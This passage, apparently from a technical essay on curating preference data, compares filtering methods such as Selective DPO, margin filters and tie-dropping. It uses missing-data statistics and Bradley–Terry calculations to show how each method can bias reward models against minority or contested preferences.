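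Agreement among judges is also weaker evidence than it looks, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), the ten are worth about 3.5 independent judges.

When a judge picks a winner in a contested pair, it can consistently favour one side. Zhang and colleagues looked at MultiPref pairs in which people disagreed about whether the model should comply or refuse. The judge preferred the response that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%, and called the rest ties. If a developer kept only the pairs where the judge picked a winner, most would stay in the training data, and nearly four out of five of their labels would favour compliance.

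## What does filtering gain?

One reason to filter preference data is that wrong labels make the trained model worse. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured this effect by adding errors on purpose. They trained a large reward model on human preferences, treated its judgements as correct, and used it to label pairs of responses written by a smaller model. They then corrupted a chosen share of the labels, trained the smaller model on the resulting data with DPO, and measured its win rate, which is how often the large reward model scored its new responses above its old ones. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, a ten-point increase in the error rate lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Earlier studies had estimated the error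 rate in real preference data at 20% to 40%, so developers may be close to the range where additional errors do much more damage.

### Errors in close pairs

Filtering helped in these experiments only when the errors were concentrated in close pairs. The filter kept a pair if the reward model's Bradley–Terry probability for the better response was above a threshold. When every label had the same chance of being wrong, filtering did nothing, because the kept and dropped sets contained the same share of errors.

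In another version, the simulated rater chose response A with probability σ((r(A) − r(B))/γ), where a larger γ produces more errors. This rater errs most often when the two rewards are close, so dropping close pairs removes the labels most likely to be wrong. A threshold of 0.8 discarded more than half the data and still improved the results at every noise rate, for both summaries and chat. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made the results worse.

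The demonstration is clean, but two of its assumptions favour the filter. First, the filter used the same reward model that later judged the results, whereas a real developer has only an estimate of the true gap. Second, the experiment counts every departure from that model's choice as an error. The formula for the simulated rater is also the Bradley–Terry formula for how a population's preferences divide, so the experiment would treat a 70 to 30 split over the care home as a 30% error rate. The result applies to pairs with one right answer that raters sometimes miss.

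### Removing the hardest half

The largest gains come from a method called Selective DPO. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some correctly labelled pairs are too difficult for a given model and make it worse. They measure difficulty as follows:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a model on each with DPO.
2. Use each model to compute the DPO loss on the half it has not seen.
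3. Repeat with two more random splits, which gives six models in total and three losses for every pair, and average the three.
4. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss and train on them from easiest to hardest.

A pair gets a high loss if models trained on other pairs predict the opposite label. The ranking of pairs by loss is fairly stable. It correlates at 0.92 to 0.93 with the number of training steps a model needs before it reliably favours the chosen response, and models learned the pairs in a similar order across repeated runs.

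On UltraFeedback, the team kept the easiest half of the pairs. The table compares the results with those of ordinary DPO on all the pairs. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure win rates against a GPT-4 model, with another model as judge. MT-Bench scores answers out of 10, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Benchmark | Mistral-7B, all pairs | Mistral-7B, easiest half | Llama-3-8B, all pairs | Llama-3-8B, easiest half |
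|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| MT-Bench, marked by GPT-4 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| GSM8K | 30.4% | 14.5% | 54.8% | 48.8% |

The AlpacaEval gains of 9.8 and 16.4 points are probably somewhat inflated, because the team chose the 50% cut-off after seeing win rates on the same 805 prompts. But scores on Arena-Hard, which the team didn't use to choose the cut-off, still rose by 7 to 8 points. The improvement came from dropping pairs rather than sorting them, since models trained on the easy pairs in random order did about as well.

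If the hard pairs do harm because they are mislabelled, reversing their labels should help. Gao, Li and colleagues tried this on the hardest 40% of Argilla-7k, a smaller and cleaner dataset, and performance still fell once training reached those pairs. On UltraFeedback, they reversed only the labels that conflicted with a separate reward model's scores, which raised Mistral's AlpacaEval win rate from 12.5% to just 13.1%. They conclude that most of the hard pairs are correctly labelled but beyond the model's capacity.

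The first test is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a third of the hardest labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave two thirds wrong. Some of the very hardest pairs do seem to be mislabelled. In one, the user asks for punctuation to be added to a line about a ferry trip. The rejected response adds it, while the chosen response goes on to describe the scenery. Pairs near the cut-off look different. They include a long addition problem and a translation from Japanese into Filipino, both labelled correctly.

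Reversing "difficult" labels wouldn't repair a contested pair either, because it would turn votes for B into votes for A. If the scoring models have learned the 70 to 30 split, a label for A has a loss of −ln 0.7, or 0.36, and a label for B has a loss of −ln 0.3, or 1.20. Selective DPO would therefore tend to keep the majority's labels as easy and drop the minority's as difficult. An entropy filter would treat both labels the same.

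### Difficulty depends on the model

Larger models can use more of the data. The Selective DPO team trained Qwen 2.5 models on Argilla-7k, adding pairs from easiest to hardest. Performance peaked at an estimated 64% of the pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. If the difficulty rankings are similar across sizes, as the team's comparisons suggest, nearly half of the pairs that were too hard for the smallest model were useful to the largest.

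A filtered dataset reflects the limits of the model that filtered it. In a direct test, a 7B model did slightly worse with a difficulty ranking from 3B models than with its own. Developers who reuse old filtered datasets to train stronger models may therefore be leaving out pairs that those models could learn from.

Greater capacity helps a model with long addition, but in the care home example, the loss on a label for B stays at 1.20 for a perfectly fitted model of any size. As models improve, I expect contested and mislabelled pairs to make up a growing share of the pairs that still look difficult. The experiments described here did not test this, and their largest model has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

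Filtering can also remove useful training examples. All four models that the team tested scored lower on GSM8K, a math benchmark, after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO, and Mistral's score fell by half. This was partly because Mistral often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the scoring script rejected, but the team also blames the removal of mathematical examples. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought Mistral's score back up to 28.6%.

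### The argument for large, consistent differences

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, give a mathematical reason to prefer clear-cut pairs. A single label records a preference as all or nothing, even if only a fraction p of people would prefer the chosen response. They compare the training loss computed from the label with the loss computed from p, and derive a mean squared difference of

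[Var(p) + (E(p) − 1)²] × E[(ln(s / (1 − s)))²],

where s is the reward model's predicted probability for the chosen response. The first factor shrinks as p approaches 1 for every pair, which means that preferences are both strong and consistent. Estimating p by asking more people would be expensive. For an evenly split pair, they calculate that it takes 97 ratings to get within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

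The derivation makes two questionable assumptions. It splits the formula into two separate averages, which assumes that p is unrelated to the model's prediction, though training aims to make the two match. It also assumes that the label always marks the more popular response, but a single rater in the care-home case picks B 30% of the time. Filtering out close pairs reduces the random error in each label, but it can shift the overall balance of the labels.

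The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, and ranked the pairs of responses by the absolute difference between their rewards. They then trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest differences and used those models to train policies. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with the ones that people had preferred in the dataset.

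| Policy | All pairs | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

These are the best results from several subset sizes, which makes both kinds of subset look better than they are. The filtered ones still do better by 8 or 9 points at the 3B scale and for Llama, and by 6 for Mistral. The reward models didn't become noticeably more accurate on held-out pairs, but the average probability they gave to the labelled choice rose. Training on clear-cut pairs teaches larger reward gaps, so this rise could simply reflect greater confidence.

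When the filter kept less than 50% or 60% of the pairs, performance usually fell. Lin and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned "a relatively simplified preference" from data that was too consistent. Their explanation is close to the worry about easy consensus, even though they favour filtering.

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) report a similar gain on HH-RLHF. They tracked the loss on each pair during training and selected a half-sized subset with consistently low losses. A policy trained with a reward model fitted to this subset won 64.3% of harmlessness comparisons, against 40.3% with the full dataset. For helpfulness, the figures were 40.7% and 32.0%. A subset of "ambiguous" pairs, whose losses fluctuated, gave much worse results. It included pairs that people also found hard to tell apart.

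The same researchers warn against letting a reward model filter its own training data, because the model tends to keep the pairs that fit its existing mistakes. They had two reward models select data for each other instead. With 40% of the labels deliberately reversed, this method scored 74.4% on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, compared with 67.6% for self-filtering.

### Repairing labels and restoring pairs

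*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides good evidence that much public preference data is of little use without curation. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs did not improve the initial reward model. Adding more curated data kept helping, and about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8B reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70B parameters.

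Skywork's developers also reversed labels, with more success than in Selective DPO. When they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in discarded pairs and added those pairs back, their 8B model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Their results were probably better because they had judged the pairs individually, using people or models guided by human labels, whereas Selective DPO's first test reversed every hard label.

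Most of the benefit in their smaller experiments came from careful human work. Curation by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1. People judging the pairs without extra help raised it from 71.0 to 71.4. Giving them model-written notes on what a good answer needed raised it to 72.1, and adding search engines and other tools raised it to 74.2. The developers also looked for difficult pairs instead of avoiding them. For each human-verified pair that the reward model got wrong, they fetched up to eight similar pairs for relabelling, and fewer when the model was right and confident.

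This is a strong argument for checking uncertain labels, but only a partial one for dropping them. It also works only if checking can find a correct answer, and a contested pair doesn't have one.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) used a separate reward model to study five public datasets. In four of them, the rejected response got a higher reward than the chosen one in 20% to 30% of pairs. The paper then combined data from all five into a new dataset, UltraMix. The first version kept a pair only if the prompt was well written and not very easy, and if the chosen response's reward was higher than the rejected one's and not low. This version was 37% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, but models trained on it had only slightly higher averages over 14 benchmarks: 54.2 against 54.0 for a Llama model and 60.5 against 59.6 for a Qwen model.

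The first version did worse than TuluDPO on coding and instruction following. The filters had cut information-seeking prompts to 28.5% of the data, compared with 48.6% or 38% in TuluDPO, depending on which of the paper's counts is used. The team then added back 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, followed by 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with less polished prompts. The averages rose to 56.0 and 62.1. Restoring pairs accounted for about 90% of the total gain over TuluDPO for the Llama model and a little over 60% for the Qwen model.

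UltraMix is still 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave the best average on all eight models tested, so a smaller, selected dataset can beat a larger one. But UltraMix also contains material from four other sources, so the gain isn't due to filtering alone. The labels on the restored mathematics and coding pairs still had to match the reward model's preference, which makes sense when an answer can be wrong.

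### Keeping the hard pairs instead

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend nearly the opposite of Selective DPO. They compute each pair's gap, which is the chosen response's DPO reward minus the rejected one's, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They argue that easy pairs teach the model little because it already gets them right. In DPO, the gradient determines how strongly a pair changes the model and is proportional to σ(−gap), so a pair with a gap of 3 has about a tenth of the weight of one with a gap of 0.

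8B policies trained on the selected tenth of each of four datasets beat the same model trained on the full data in seven of eight AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, by up to 2.7 points. A random tenth also beat the full data in four of the eight, so part of the gain may come from using less data. The results for reward models are weaker, with the selected tenth giving a higher RewardBench total than the full data for only one of the four datasets. Safety scores rose and reasoning scores fell for all four, in one case from 83.5% to 61.4%.

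This conflicts directly with Selective DPO. Both methods rank pairs by the same quantity, because Selective DPO's loss is −ln σ(gap), which gets larger as the gap gets smaller. But Selective DPO drops the pairs with the smallest gaps, while the other method keeps only those. Apart from that, the main difference is which model computes the gap.

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Scoring model | What it keeps |
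|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Li and colleagues | Loss on the label | Models trained on the other half of the same data | Easiest 50% |
| Lin and colleagues | Absolute reward gap | A reward model trained on the same dataset | Largest 40% to 60% |
| Qi and colleagues | Signed reward gap | A separate model that has already had preference training | Smallest 10% |

Selective DPO's scoring models have learned the dataset's own patterns, so a small gap means that a pair breaks those patterns or is hard for that particular model. In the other study, a small gap means that a label conflicts with what an outside model learned elsewhere. A pair could easily be unusual in only one of these senses. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference between the studies, since both teams trained policies with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

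The sign of the gap also matters. Qi and colleagues justify their method for pairs with gaps at or just above zero, but they select the lowest values first, which favors the most negative gaps, where the scoring model's ranking contradicts the label. If the model contradicts at least 10% of the labels, it contradicts the label of every pair they keep. That is quite possible for UltraFeedback, since Djuhera and colleagues found 20% to 30% with a different model. Yet the reward models trained on these pairs scored 71% to 76% on RewardBench, so most of the contradicted labels were probably correct. When Lin and colleagues selected the pairs with the smallest absolute gaps first, their reward models' accuracy fell below 50%. Pairs with gaps near zero seem to be a different kind of data from pairs with strongly negative gaps, though the two studies also used different datasets.

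Qi and colleagues' method beat Selective DPO in their comparison, but they limited both methods to 10% of the data. Selective DPO's developers recommend keeping about half for UltraFeedback, and had found that keeping too few easy pairs hurts performance. The two methods have not yet been compared fairly, so it is too early to conclude that either easy or hard pairs are better in general.

### What the scores measure

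Most of the gains reported for policies were measured by having a language model judge answers to general instructions. These judges tend to favour longer answers. Adjusting for length reduces Selective DPO's AlpacaEval gains from 16.4 to 12.0 points and from 9.8 to 6.7, and its developers acknowledge that the method favours longer responses. Length was also the most common source of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*. If a filter and a judge both favour longer answers, filtering could train a model to give them to everyone, including people who prefer shorter ones, and this could then be scored as an improvement.

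A loss on contested questions would hardly show in such a score. If 40 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, about 5%, were like the care-home one, a filtered model that lost all 40 comparisons would lose at most 5 points, less than Selective DPO gained overall. The filtered model might even do better on those prompts. If the judge favours honouring the parent's wish, a model that always argues for doing so will beat one that explains both sides.

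The UltraMix results don't have this problem because they come mostly from tests with correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. They are therefore better evidence that filtering improves skills. For the same reason, they can't show whether the model has become more one-sided about anything else.

Accuracy benchmarks for reward models have a related limit, since each item has only one response marked as the winner. Some are meant to test only clear-cut cases. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for example, describes one of the seven it uses as a measure of "unambiguous correctness". For others, a model's score can be used to estimate the largest possible share of items on which raters disagree. If raters split 70 to 30 on a question, no model can predict a single rater's vote more than 70% of the time on average. Skywork's best model scores 97.8% on RewardBench, so at most about 7% of the items can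 have such a split. The same model scores 79.8% on a benchmark of real human preferences, where up to about two thirds of the items could.

This calculation is rough, and overlap between training and test data could distort it. RewardBench could also contain contested items if its labels record the majority's choice, which a model can learn to predict. In either case, a reward model that had lost the minority's view would score about as well as one that had kept it.

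RewardBench may also be a poor measure of general quality. Skywork's developers compared 31 leading open reward models and found that those scoring above 90% on it did not consistently do better on newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80%. To detect a loss of minority views, a test would have to include disputed items and record how each rater voted.

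## When does dropping data bias what is learned?

Filtering a dataset leaves a reward model with fewer examples to learn from, which makes its estimates less precise. Filtering may also bias the estimates, meaning they would stay wrong however many filtered examples the developer added. Since the 1970s, statisticians have studied when dropping records causes bias, mostly in medical and social surveys, and their results need only small changes to apply to preference pairs. Bias is an error relative to some target, and preference data has several possible targets.

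### Biased relative to what?

One target is the population share, the proportion of people who would prefer each response. The Bradley–Terry model suits this target. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains the usual interpretation, in which a rater is drawn at random. Each rater has a fixed opinion, but opinions differ between raters. If these differences follow a logistic distribution, the Bradley–Terry probability for A is the share of people who prefer A. In the care-home case, the target is 70%, so a reward model that predicts 93% is wrong.

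A developer might instead care only about the majority's choice. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to select good responses only has to rank them correctly, so any distortion that preserves the order is harmless. By this standard, predicting 93% is as good as predicting 70%, because both favour A. But the two predictions would still train a policy differently, because RLHF and DPO respond to the size of a reward gap as well as its direction.

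The target could also be each group's own preferences. Suppose four fifths of the raters belong to a group in which 80% prefer A, and the rest to a group in which 30% do. The overall share preferring A is again 70%, but most people in the smaller group want B. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, warn that a model tuned to the average may serve such a group badly. Even complete data misses this target if nobody recorded each rater's group.

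Sharpening towards the majority is therefore an error if the target is the population share or each group's preferences, but not necessarily if the target is the majority's choice. For questions with a correct answer, such as the one about Australia's capital, the target is that answer. Unless otherwise stated, the calculations below use the population share as the target, because the Bradley–Terry loss estimates it when no data is missing.

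### Three kinds of missing data

Let X stand for a prompt and its two responses, and Y for the label. Let R be 1 if the filter keeps a judgement and 0 if it drops it. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

- **Missing completely at random (MCAR):** P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1). Every judgement has the same chance of surviving.
- **Missing at random (MAR):** P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). Survival may depend on the prompt and responses, but not on the label once these are fixed.
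- **Missing not at random (MNAR):** P(R = 1 | X, Y) changes with Y even among pairs with the same X.

The distinction comes from Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, which asked when an analyst may ignore the process that removed the data. For estimates based on likelihood, such as a reward model's, the process can be ignored if the data are missing at random and the parameters of the removal process are distinct from those being estimated. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, trace how the terms developed. Rubin's paper did not mention "missing completely at random", and Little and Rubin's textbook later wrote the condition for missing at random as

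f(M | Y, φ) = f(M | Y_obs, φ) for all values of Y_mis and φ.

In their notation, M is the pattern of missing values, Y is all the data, Y_obs and Y_mis are its observed and missing parts, and φ is the unknown parameters of the removal process. The second condition in the list applies the same idea when X is always visible and only labels go missing.

The name "missing at random" is misleading, and *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) notes that several authors have called it a misnomer. A rule that drops every pair with a score below 2 involves no chance, but the labels are still missing at random if the score depends only on the text.

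*Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the three types of missing data with a survey of teenagers' cannabis use. Answers lost to a printer fault are missing completely at random. If cannabis users' answers are missing more often only because poorer families were less likely to attend the clinic, and the survey recorded family circumstances, the answers are missing at random. If users don't answer because they fear their parents will find out, the answers are missing not at random. The observed answers alone can't distinguish the last two cases, because doing so requires the missing answers.

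Developers who filter preference data usually know more about what is missing than the survey's analysts do. They wrote the rule that removed the data, and they once had the labels for the removed cases, except any that the rule prevented from being labelled.

### Which rules distort the kept labels?

Suppose that a share p of people prefers A, and that the filter keeps a label for A with probability k_A and a label for B with probability k_B. Among the labels that survive, the odds in favour of A are

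[p / (1 − p)] × [k_A / k_B].

The reward gap between A and B that fits the surviving labels is the original gap plus ln(k_A / k_B), where k_A and k_B are the fractions of labels for A and for B that the filter keeps. If the filter keeps the same fraction of both, the gap is unchanged, even if nearly all the data is dropped. If it keeps every label for A and half of those for B, a 70% share for A becomes 82%.

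| Filtering rule | What survival depends on | Type | Effect on the kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset | Nothing | MCAR | None |
| Score threshold fixed before labelling | Prompt and responses | MAR | None, but some kinds of pair disappear |
| Unanimity | The raters' labels | MNAR | Tilt towards the majority |
| Agreement with a reward model | The label, compared with the model's choice | MNAR | Tilt towards the model's choice |
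| Low validation loss | The label, compared with other models' predictions | MNAR | Tilt towards those predictions |
| Strong stated preference | The strength of feeling behind the label | MNAR | Tilt towards the side that feels more strongly |
| Removal of unusual raters | Who the rater is | MNAR if the relevant traits are unrecorded | Tilt towards the remaining raters |

AERO's entropy test applies a threshold before labelling. UltraMix's first filter and Skywork's automatic checks compared labels with a reward model's choice, and Selective DPO ranked pairs by validation loss. When all three raters must agree, k_A / k_B equals the square of the original odds, which is why the reward gap in the care-home case tripled.

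Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, showed when dropping data biases a logistic regression. Their results apply to a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of text features, because that model is a logistic regression of which response was preferred (Y) on the feature differences between the two responses (X). If dropping depends only on X, every coefficient remains unbiased in large samples. If it depends only on Y, just the intercept is biased. Medical researchers rely on this when they recruit patients and healthy people at different rates. If dropping depends on both, the feature coefficients are generally biased, unless the chance of keeping an example is the product of a part that depends only on X and a part that depends only on Y.

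The exception for outcome-only dropping does little to protect preference filters from bias. In a preference pair, the outcome is whether the first or second response won. A rule that depended only on this might, for example, drop a third of the pairs in which the first response won, and randomising the order would cancel most of the effect. Actual filters check whether the label matches the popular or predicted answer, which is sometimes the first response and sometimes the second, so whether a pair is kept depends on the text and the label together.

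A filtering rule can depend weakly on the labels even if it doesn't use them directly. Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the largest absolute reward gaps, but they computed those gaps with a model they had trained on the same labels. If the model has partly memorised a surprising vote for B, its gap in favour of A shrinks, so the filter is more likely to drop the pair.

#### Strength of preference

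Meta's rule for Llama 3 discarded slight preferences, so it depended on how strongly a rater felt, which a binary label records only coarsely. Cornish, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) studied a medical equivalent in *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome*. They simulated a yes-or-no diagnosis of depression based on a continuous score, and estimated its association with the mother's smoking during pregnancy. The bias was generally small when whether an outcome was missing depended only on the score, unless that dependence was strong. When it also depended on smoking and on the interaction between smoking and the score, the estimated log odds ratio was off by 7% with a fifth of the outcomes missing and by 34% with four fifths missing.

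A strength filter is an extreme case, since the chance of keeping a vote jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. It also removes the middle of the scale instead of thinning out one end, so the percentages from the simulation do not apply. The direction of the bias is uncertain, and the filter can favour a minority with strong views. Suppose that 40% of those who prefer A in the care-home case feel strongly about it, compared with 80% of those who prefer B. The filter would keep 28 votes for A and 24 for B out of every 100, and the apparent share for A would fall from 70% to 54%.

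#### Who the raters are

Removing particular raters can have the same effect as removing particular labels. HelpSteer2 excluded annotators who consistently disagreed with the others. In the example with two groups of raters, removing half of the smaller group's judgements would raise the overall share for A from 70% to 74%, and removing the whole group would raise it to 80%. The remaining labels would still accurately reflect the views of the group they came from. If the dataset recorded group membership, a developer could account for the loss as long as some of each group remained. Without that record, the labels are missing not at random, because the rater's group predicts both the label and whether it is kept.

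Filtering prompts by topic can disproportionately remove the judgements of one group of users. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask more technical questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. If users judge the responses to their own prompts, a filter that drops long, jargon-heavy prompts would remove many of the experts' judgements, even though it uses no information about who made them.

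### What happens where no data remains?

Faithful labels don't help with kinds of pairs that the filter removes entirely. Positivity is the condition that every kind of case x has a nonzero probability of being kept, or P(R = 1 | X = x) > 0. A fixed score threshold violates this condition because it drops every pair that scores below it, so collecting more data under the same rule never supplies the missing pairs.

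Language data cannot satisfy positivity literally, since no dataset contains every prompt and response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose a weaker condition, latent positivity, which requires only that every combination of the features that matter to raters has some chance of appearing. A reward model can then predict preferences about a new text from training texts with the same features.

In a simplified version of the care-home case, suppose that respecting the parent's wishes adds 2 to a response's reward and keeping the parent safe adds 1.15. Response A is better on wishes and B on safety, so the reward gap is 0.85, which gives the 70 to 30 split. When one response is better on wishes and the two are equally safe, the gap is 2 and 88% of people prefer that response. When one is better on both, the gap is 3.15 and 96% prefer it.

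A margin filter at 1.5 would drop every pair in which the two values conflict, but the remaining pairs would still reveal both weights. Pairs with a gap of 2 give the weight of wishes, and the difference between 3.15 and 2 gives the weight of safety. A model that adds up the weights would correctly predict 70% for the conflicts without having seen any.

At a threshold of 2.5, the only pairs left are those in which one response is better on both wishes and safety. These pairs show that the two weights add up to 3.15, but not how that total is split between wishes and safety. Putting all the weight on wishes fits the data perfectly, and so does putting it all on safety, but the first predicts that 96% of people would choose A in the care-home case and the second predicts 4%.

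#### When the model is wrong

The milder filter is safe only if the model is well specified, meaning that it can represent how people judge. The textbook section *When not to use multiple imputation* gives this condition for the general result that regression coefficients stay unbiased when dropping data does not depend on the outcome. Suppose people give safety extra weight when it conflicts with someone's wishes, so that 60% prefer B in the care-home case. The easy pairs contain no sign of this, so a model that adds fixed weights would fit them perfectly and still predict that 70% prefer A.

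Trained on all the data, this misspecified model would fit a compromise between the easy pairs and the conflicts. After filtering, it fits only the easy pairs and extrapolates from them to the conflicts. Bartlett and colleagues describe the same effect in medical data, where a model that leaves out an interaction estimates an average over whichever records remain. They expect the extra bias to be small if the model is only slightly wrong.

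Neural reward models are flexible enough to learn that safety matters more in a conflict, but they need examples of conflicts to do so. Sun and colleagues point out that each response typically appears in a single comparison, so the model has to generalise from similar texts. If a filter has removed the conflicts, the similar texts that remain may be about a care home but not contain the dilemma.

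Misspecification can also make a filter reverse the majority's choice, even though all the labels it keeps are faithful. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) constructs an example with three responses. With one choice of scale, 52.5% of raters' choices favor A over B, 52.5% favor A over C and 62% favor B over C, so majorities rank A first, B second and C third. But no set of Bradley–Terry rewards fits all three figures, because the gap between A and C should equal the A–B gap plus the B–C gap, and it is much smaller. The fit therefore depends on how often each comparison appears, and it ranks B above A if all three are equally common.

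The same calculation puts A first if each of A's two comparisons is four times as common as the comparison between B and C. If a margin filter then removes three quarters of the data for each of A's comparisons because they are close, all three comparisons become equally common and B overtakes A. The differences in this example are small, but a developer who wants only the majority's choice still can't assume that filtering out close pairs is harmless.

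### How much can a close pair teach?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative about the reward gap between two responses when raters are evenly split between them. Let d be the gap between responses A and B, and let p = σ(d) be the probability that a rater chooses A. The log-likelihood of a label is ln σ(d) if the rater chose A and ln σ(−d) if the rater chose B. In both cases, its curvature has magnitude p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. This quantity, called the Fisher information, measures how sharply the label narrows down d.

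The information one label gives about the reward gap is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split, 0.21 for a 70 to 30 split and 0.0475 for a 95 to 5 split. One label on the care-home pair therefore gives more information about the gap than four labels on a pair that nearly everyone judges the same way. Lin and colleagues point out that even splits take the most ratings to measure, but they were estimating p itself, not the reward gap. Near an even split, a small change in reward produces a large change in p, so even a rough estimate of p narrows down the reward gap well.

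The formula gives a label's information about one pair's gap, but for a reward model that scores features of the text, the information also depends on how much the two responses differ. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies the theory of experimental design and recommends nontrivial comparisons that cover a varied range of features. If z is the difference between the two responses' features, a label contributes p(1 − p) z zᵀ to the model's information matrix. Two nearly identical running plans have a z close to zero, so the label adds almost no information even though p is 0.5. The care-home responses differ greatly and people remain divided over them, so the label is highly informative about how people weigh wishes against safety. A margin filter drops both kinds of pairs, even though the second is far more informative.

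Losing informative pairs makes estimates less precise but does not by itself bias them. The calculation also assumes that every split reflects a real difference in preference, as the Bradley–Terry model does. Gao, Alon and Metzler showed experimentally that filtering out close pairs helps when those pairs contain most of the errors.

Some even splits occur because raters miss an important difference. Xing distinguishes pairs that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", such as a fluent, misleading answer beside an honest one. In this model, the log odds of a rater's choice are

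η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference the rater would see after careful thought, β is how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a bias towards, say, the longer response. If β is near zero and there is no such bias, votes split evenly however large Δ is. The information about Δ is β²p(1 − p), so halving the attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to find out which response is better.

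When hurried raters miss the difference between an honest answer and a misleading one, their votes split about evenly, so dropping the pair loses little information from the labels. But keeping it can teach a standard reward model that the two answers are about equally good. Raters who take more care would help, while more votes from hurried raters would mostly reproduce the even split.

### What happens when developers drop ties?

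Developers often discard ties, as HelpSteer3's did when they trained reward models. Whether this biases the remaining labels depends on why people call ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang et al., 2024) describes two classic models that lead to different conclusions. If a response's strength is the exponential of its reward, and a and b are the strengths of responses A and B, then the Bradley–Terry odds for A over B are a/b.

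Davidson's model (1970) makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

- P(A wins) = a / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))
- P(B wins) = b / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))
- P(tie) = 2ν√(ab) / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

A larger ν means more ties. The two win probabilities share a denominator, so their ratio is always a/b. The labels left after dropping ties therefore follow the original Bradley–Terry model exactly. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, show that the model splits into two steps. Whether the judge declares a winner depends only on the size of the reward gap, and the choice of winner then follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

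Rao and Kupper's model (1967) starts from the idea that people can't perceive very small differences. A rater declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, ln ν:

- P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)
- P(B wins) = b / (b + νa)
- P(tie) = whatever probability remains

Suppose that the true odds of A over B are 2, so two thirds of people would choose A if they had to decide and could perceive even the smallest difference. With ν = 2, A wins with probability 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5 and B wins with probability 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The other 30% are ties. Dropping them leaves odds of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

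| True odds of 2 | A wins | B wins | Tie | Odds after dropping ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, ν = 0.5 | 45.3% | 22.7% | 32.0% | 2.0 |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 2 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 2.5 |

With these settings, ties are equally common in the two models when the responses are equally good. The overall number of ties would therefore be little help in determining which model is right, although only one of the models produces a bias.

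The bias arises because people who lean towards the less popular response are more likely to fall below the threshold. In the Rao–Kupper example, 75% of those who lean towards A declare A the winner, while 60% of those who lean towards B declare B the winner. The ratio k_A / k_B is 1.25, which raises the odds for A from 2 to 2.5. For the care-home pair, the same threshold would raise the apparent share for A from 70% to 75%. As the threshold rises, the kept odds approach the square of the true odds, so dropping ties can at most double the reward gap.

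If raters' feelings follow this model, a strength filter like Llama 3's has the same effect, because discarding "slightly better" judgements amounts to treating them as ties. The model assumes that feelings vary in the same way on both sides, which was not true in the earlier example, where supporters of B felt more strongly.

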